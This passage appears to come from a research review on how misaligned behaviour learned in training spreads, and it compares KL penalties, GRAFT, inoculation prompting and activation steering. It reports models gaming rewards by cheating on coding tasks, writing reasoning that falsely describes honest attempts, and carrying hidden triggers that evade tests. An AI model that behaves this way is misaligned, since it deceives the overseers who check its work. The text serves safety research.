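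Cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, which is surprising because the penalty doesn't apply there directly. The researchers suggest that discouraging the exploit under one prompt makes it rarer under all of them, leaving few instances for reinforcement learning to reward. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a rare feature grows very slowly. A weight of 0.01, a fifth of the one in the table, still kept cheating at or below 0.7% under these four prompts. The rate was 7.6% under a prompt that explained the loophole and encouraged the model to use it.

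In supervised training, the penalty mostly confined a learned behavior to the prompt used in training. Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins under a helpful-assistant prompt, also mentioned them in 39.4% of responses under other prompts. With the penalty, this fell to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly from 56.0% to 61.0%. Mixing in saved responses from the original model worked about as well, which is useful for developers who can't easily add a term to the loss.

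Confining a behavior can also turn a meaningless cue into a precise trigger. The same researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice under a system prompt that contained only a session number. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with the number and 48.8% of the time under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%, so testing without the number would have missed nearly all of the misaligned behavior.

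The method came from the persona account, but it doesn't depend on that account being right. Penalizing mentions of goblins under the default prompt should reduce them whether they are part of a persona or spread through shared weights. It would not reduce the influence of a triangle that had gained value, because the default prompts contain no triangles. To cover that case, the developer would have to add triangles to some of the prompts where the penalty applies.

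### What else a KL penalty can do

KL penalties have done less well in other studies. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in nine supervised experiments, each with one trait they wanted the model to learn and one they didn't. A KL penalty on neutral chat data performed worst overall. They wanted the good trait, such as answering in French, to spread to unrelated prompts, and the penalty limited that spread too. A developer who wants new skills to stay in one domain might accept this, but it would be a problem when training a model to be more honest everywhere.

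A penalty can also discourage a model from admitting what it is doing. Golechha and colleagues found that with an ordinary KL penalty, models could still learn to cheat on programming tasks while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt. Those models were less misaligned on other tests, but their reasoning would have misled someone checking it for cheating.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a reason why containment requires an added constraint in training. A model can learn bad behavior that stays narrow if it is trained with a KL penalty, but otherwise it tends to learn general misalignment, which fits the training data better and is more stable when the researchers perturb the model.

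### Sending unwanted learning to removable weights

Ward and colleagues also use their imperfect monitor to choose which neurons each response updates. They add two sets of neurons to the model before reinforcement learning. Responses that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets, while flagged responses update only one, which the researchers delete after training. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for cheating in ways the monitor misses.

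In the number game, Qwen3-8B used the detectable trick in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. Afterward, it hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. Deleting one set of neurons without first directing the flagged responses to it left cheating at about 22%.

This method, called GRAFT, doesn't require a theory of why behavior spreads, but it needs a monitor that can detect some of the unwanted behavior. It can also remove useful behavior too. Africa and Holmes tested it on reckless sports advice that included useful historical background. With GRAFT, Gemma kept the background in only 13% of answers, compared with 89% with their own method.

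### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that requests or permits a behavior, then removes the instruction before release. The instruction changes what the behavior implies about the model's character.

Inoculation may also work by slowing the growth of the habit. Under the rule for how habits grow, growth is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses with the behavior. If the instruction raises that share from 50% to 99%, growth slows to about 4% of its previous rate. Inoculation could therefore work even if the model has no character for training to change.

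MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reported cheating rates of 23% to 45% despite inoculation. Anthropic measured misconduct on other tasks, while the later study measured the cheating itself, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models still cheated but were only about as misaligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

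The instructions also differed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, the inoculation prompt explained the loophole, but the ordinary training prompt did not. Jose and Stastny followed Anthropic in describing the exploits to all of their models, so inoculation only added permission to use them. An instruction that reveals an exploit can lead the model to use it in every response in a GRPO group. The model then learns nothing about programming from that group, because every advantage is zero. This may be why the inoculated models gained no accuracy.

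Results conflict even among studies that measure cheating directly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number game, two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. When Ward and colleagues tried inoculation in the same game with one of those models, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that asked models to hack was associated with the highest average misalignment, but the low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret, as acknowledged in a reply to a reader's question.

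A more basic limit of inoculation against accidental spillover is that the developer has to know what the behavior is and be able to bring it out with a prompt. Riché and colleagues found that inoculation worked poorly for a secret code the model couldn't yet write and for hate speech it refused to produce. They had more success when they trained a small removable adapter to show the unwanted trait, then kept it attached and frozen while the model learned its task.

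### Steering and ablation during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea to activations. The developer finds a direction for an unwanted trait, often called a persona vector, and adds it while the model trains. After training, the developer stops adding it. Concept ablation instead removes the direction from the activations throughout training. With $\hat v$ as the direction and $\alpha$ as the strength of the steering, the operations are

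$$h + \alpha\hat v \quad\text{(preventative steering)}, \qquad h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v \quad\text{(concept ablation)}.$$

Adding the unwanted trait through steering during training can help because it leaves the weights less to learn. Suppose the training data fit best when the model's activations are at 3 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 0. If steering adds $s$, the weights need to learn a shift of only $3 - s$.

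| During training | Shift the weights learn | Position after training |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3 | 3 |
| Add 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Remove the direction | None, since a shift would have no effect | 0 |

Subtracting the trait during training therefore makes the model learn more of it. Real models are more complicated, but Drake and Eberstadt found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. Steering it away from a misaligned persona during training raised misaligned answers from about 24% to an average of 50% over three runs. Steering in random directions gave 15% to 19%.

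Ablating a persona direction while training a larger model on insecure code reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%. Ablating a random direction left the rate at 4.4%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast with the medical experiment mainly to the data. They argue that a model trained on insecure code uses the persona as a shortcut, which ablation can block, while a model trained on bad medical advice learns a more widely distributed solution that includes the persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the medical experiment subtracted a vector rather than ablating a direction. Ablating the direction during medical training would help show whether the data or the operation explains the contrast.

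These experiments used supervised learning. Ward and colleagues' number game used reinforcement learning, and preventative steering reduced cheating there without eliminating it. Preventative steering also did better than ablation on average across Riché and colleagues' nine experiments, though the uncertainty was large.

Methods that act on activations depend most on correctly identifying the cause of spillover. If the cause is a general sense of good and bad, a persona vector won't help much, and Han and colleagues' maze axis would be the direction to try. Steering could also cause spillover of its own. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that earlier work on preventative steering checked whether models kept their capabilities but not whether they still refused harmful requests.

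### Fixes that leave the behavior waiting for a cue

A model can pass ordinary tests after one of these fixes and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

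Diluting bad data with good data hid the problem in a similar way. When 90% of GPT-4o's training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples contained insecure code.

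Later training on good examples worked better but not perfectly. A model that had first learned to write insecure code was then trained on 10,000 helpful conversations. It still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without it. Bouton and Bolles saw a similar pattern in rats, which lost their fear in one box but showed it again in another.

Inoculation can leave especially unpredictable triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. The model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. When they inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the models from most training runs almost never gave this answer. Restoring the instruction brought the answer back nearly every time. Even telling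 the models never to adopt unexpected characters brought it back in a substantial share of responses.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, which often include written reasoning, and both features may reduce this risk. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on examples of obvious lies paired with an inoculation prompt. Repeating that prompt after training produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the examples, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped a different model. Both results come from supervised training, so they only suggest what reinforcement learning would do.

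The risk matters in practice because, as Africa and Holmes report, Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6. Africa and Holmes try to make the trigger unavailable by teaching the model a new token that stands for the unwanted behavior, using it as the inoculation prompt, and deleting it before release. When given the usual English instruction, a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after ordinary inoculation and 0.1% of the time after theirs. However, the model had still learned the behavior, which returned when they put the token back. The method also failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment.

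### Choosing measures before the cause is known

A team that can't yet tell which account is right can start from what each one predicts about the available measures:

| Likely cause | Measures that should help most | Measures that may do little |
|---|---|---|
| General sense of good and bad | Varying cues, if a cue has gained value; limiting change on unrelated prompts | Permission to misbehave; persona vectors |
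| Strengthened habits | Removing the reward; filtering recycled outputs | Persona vectors, if the habit isn't part of a character |
| Change of persona | Inoculation; limiting change under the default prompt | Varying a meaningless cue |
| Little spillover from reinforcement learning | Correcting bad rewards; checking supervised data | Changes to a reward that is already accurate |

Correcting the reward, varying known cues and filtering recycled outputs are sensible first steps because they help under more than one explanation of spillover and don't make a behavior appear only when a trigger is present. A team could then add persona-preserving regularization with a small weight, using several system prompts and some of the incidental cues from training. This method has the best results so far in reinforcement learning, but those results come from one small model and one kind of exploit,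 so a short trial run would be sensible first.

Inoculation is better kept for a known exploit that the team can't remove from the reward. The instruction should permit the behavior without explaining how to do it, unless the model already knows how. The team should pilot steering and ablation on the same data, and should not subtract a persona vector during training. After any of these measures, tests should include the formats, phrases and system prompts that accompanied the unwanted behavior, since without them the model might pass only because the trigger was missing.

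The pilot runs can also help identify the cause of spillover if the team adds one measure at a time. If permission to cheat removes misconduct elsewhere but the model still cheats, a change of persona becomes a more likely cause. If placing a symbol at random removes an effect that appeared only with that symbol, the symbol had acquired either value or control over a habit. Offering the symbol in an unrelated choice could help show which.
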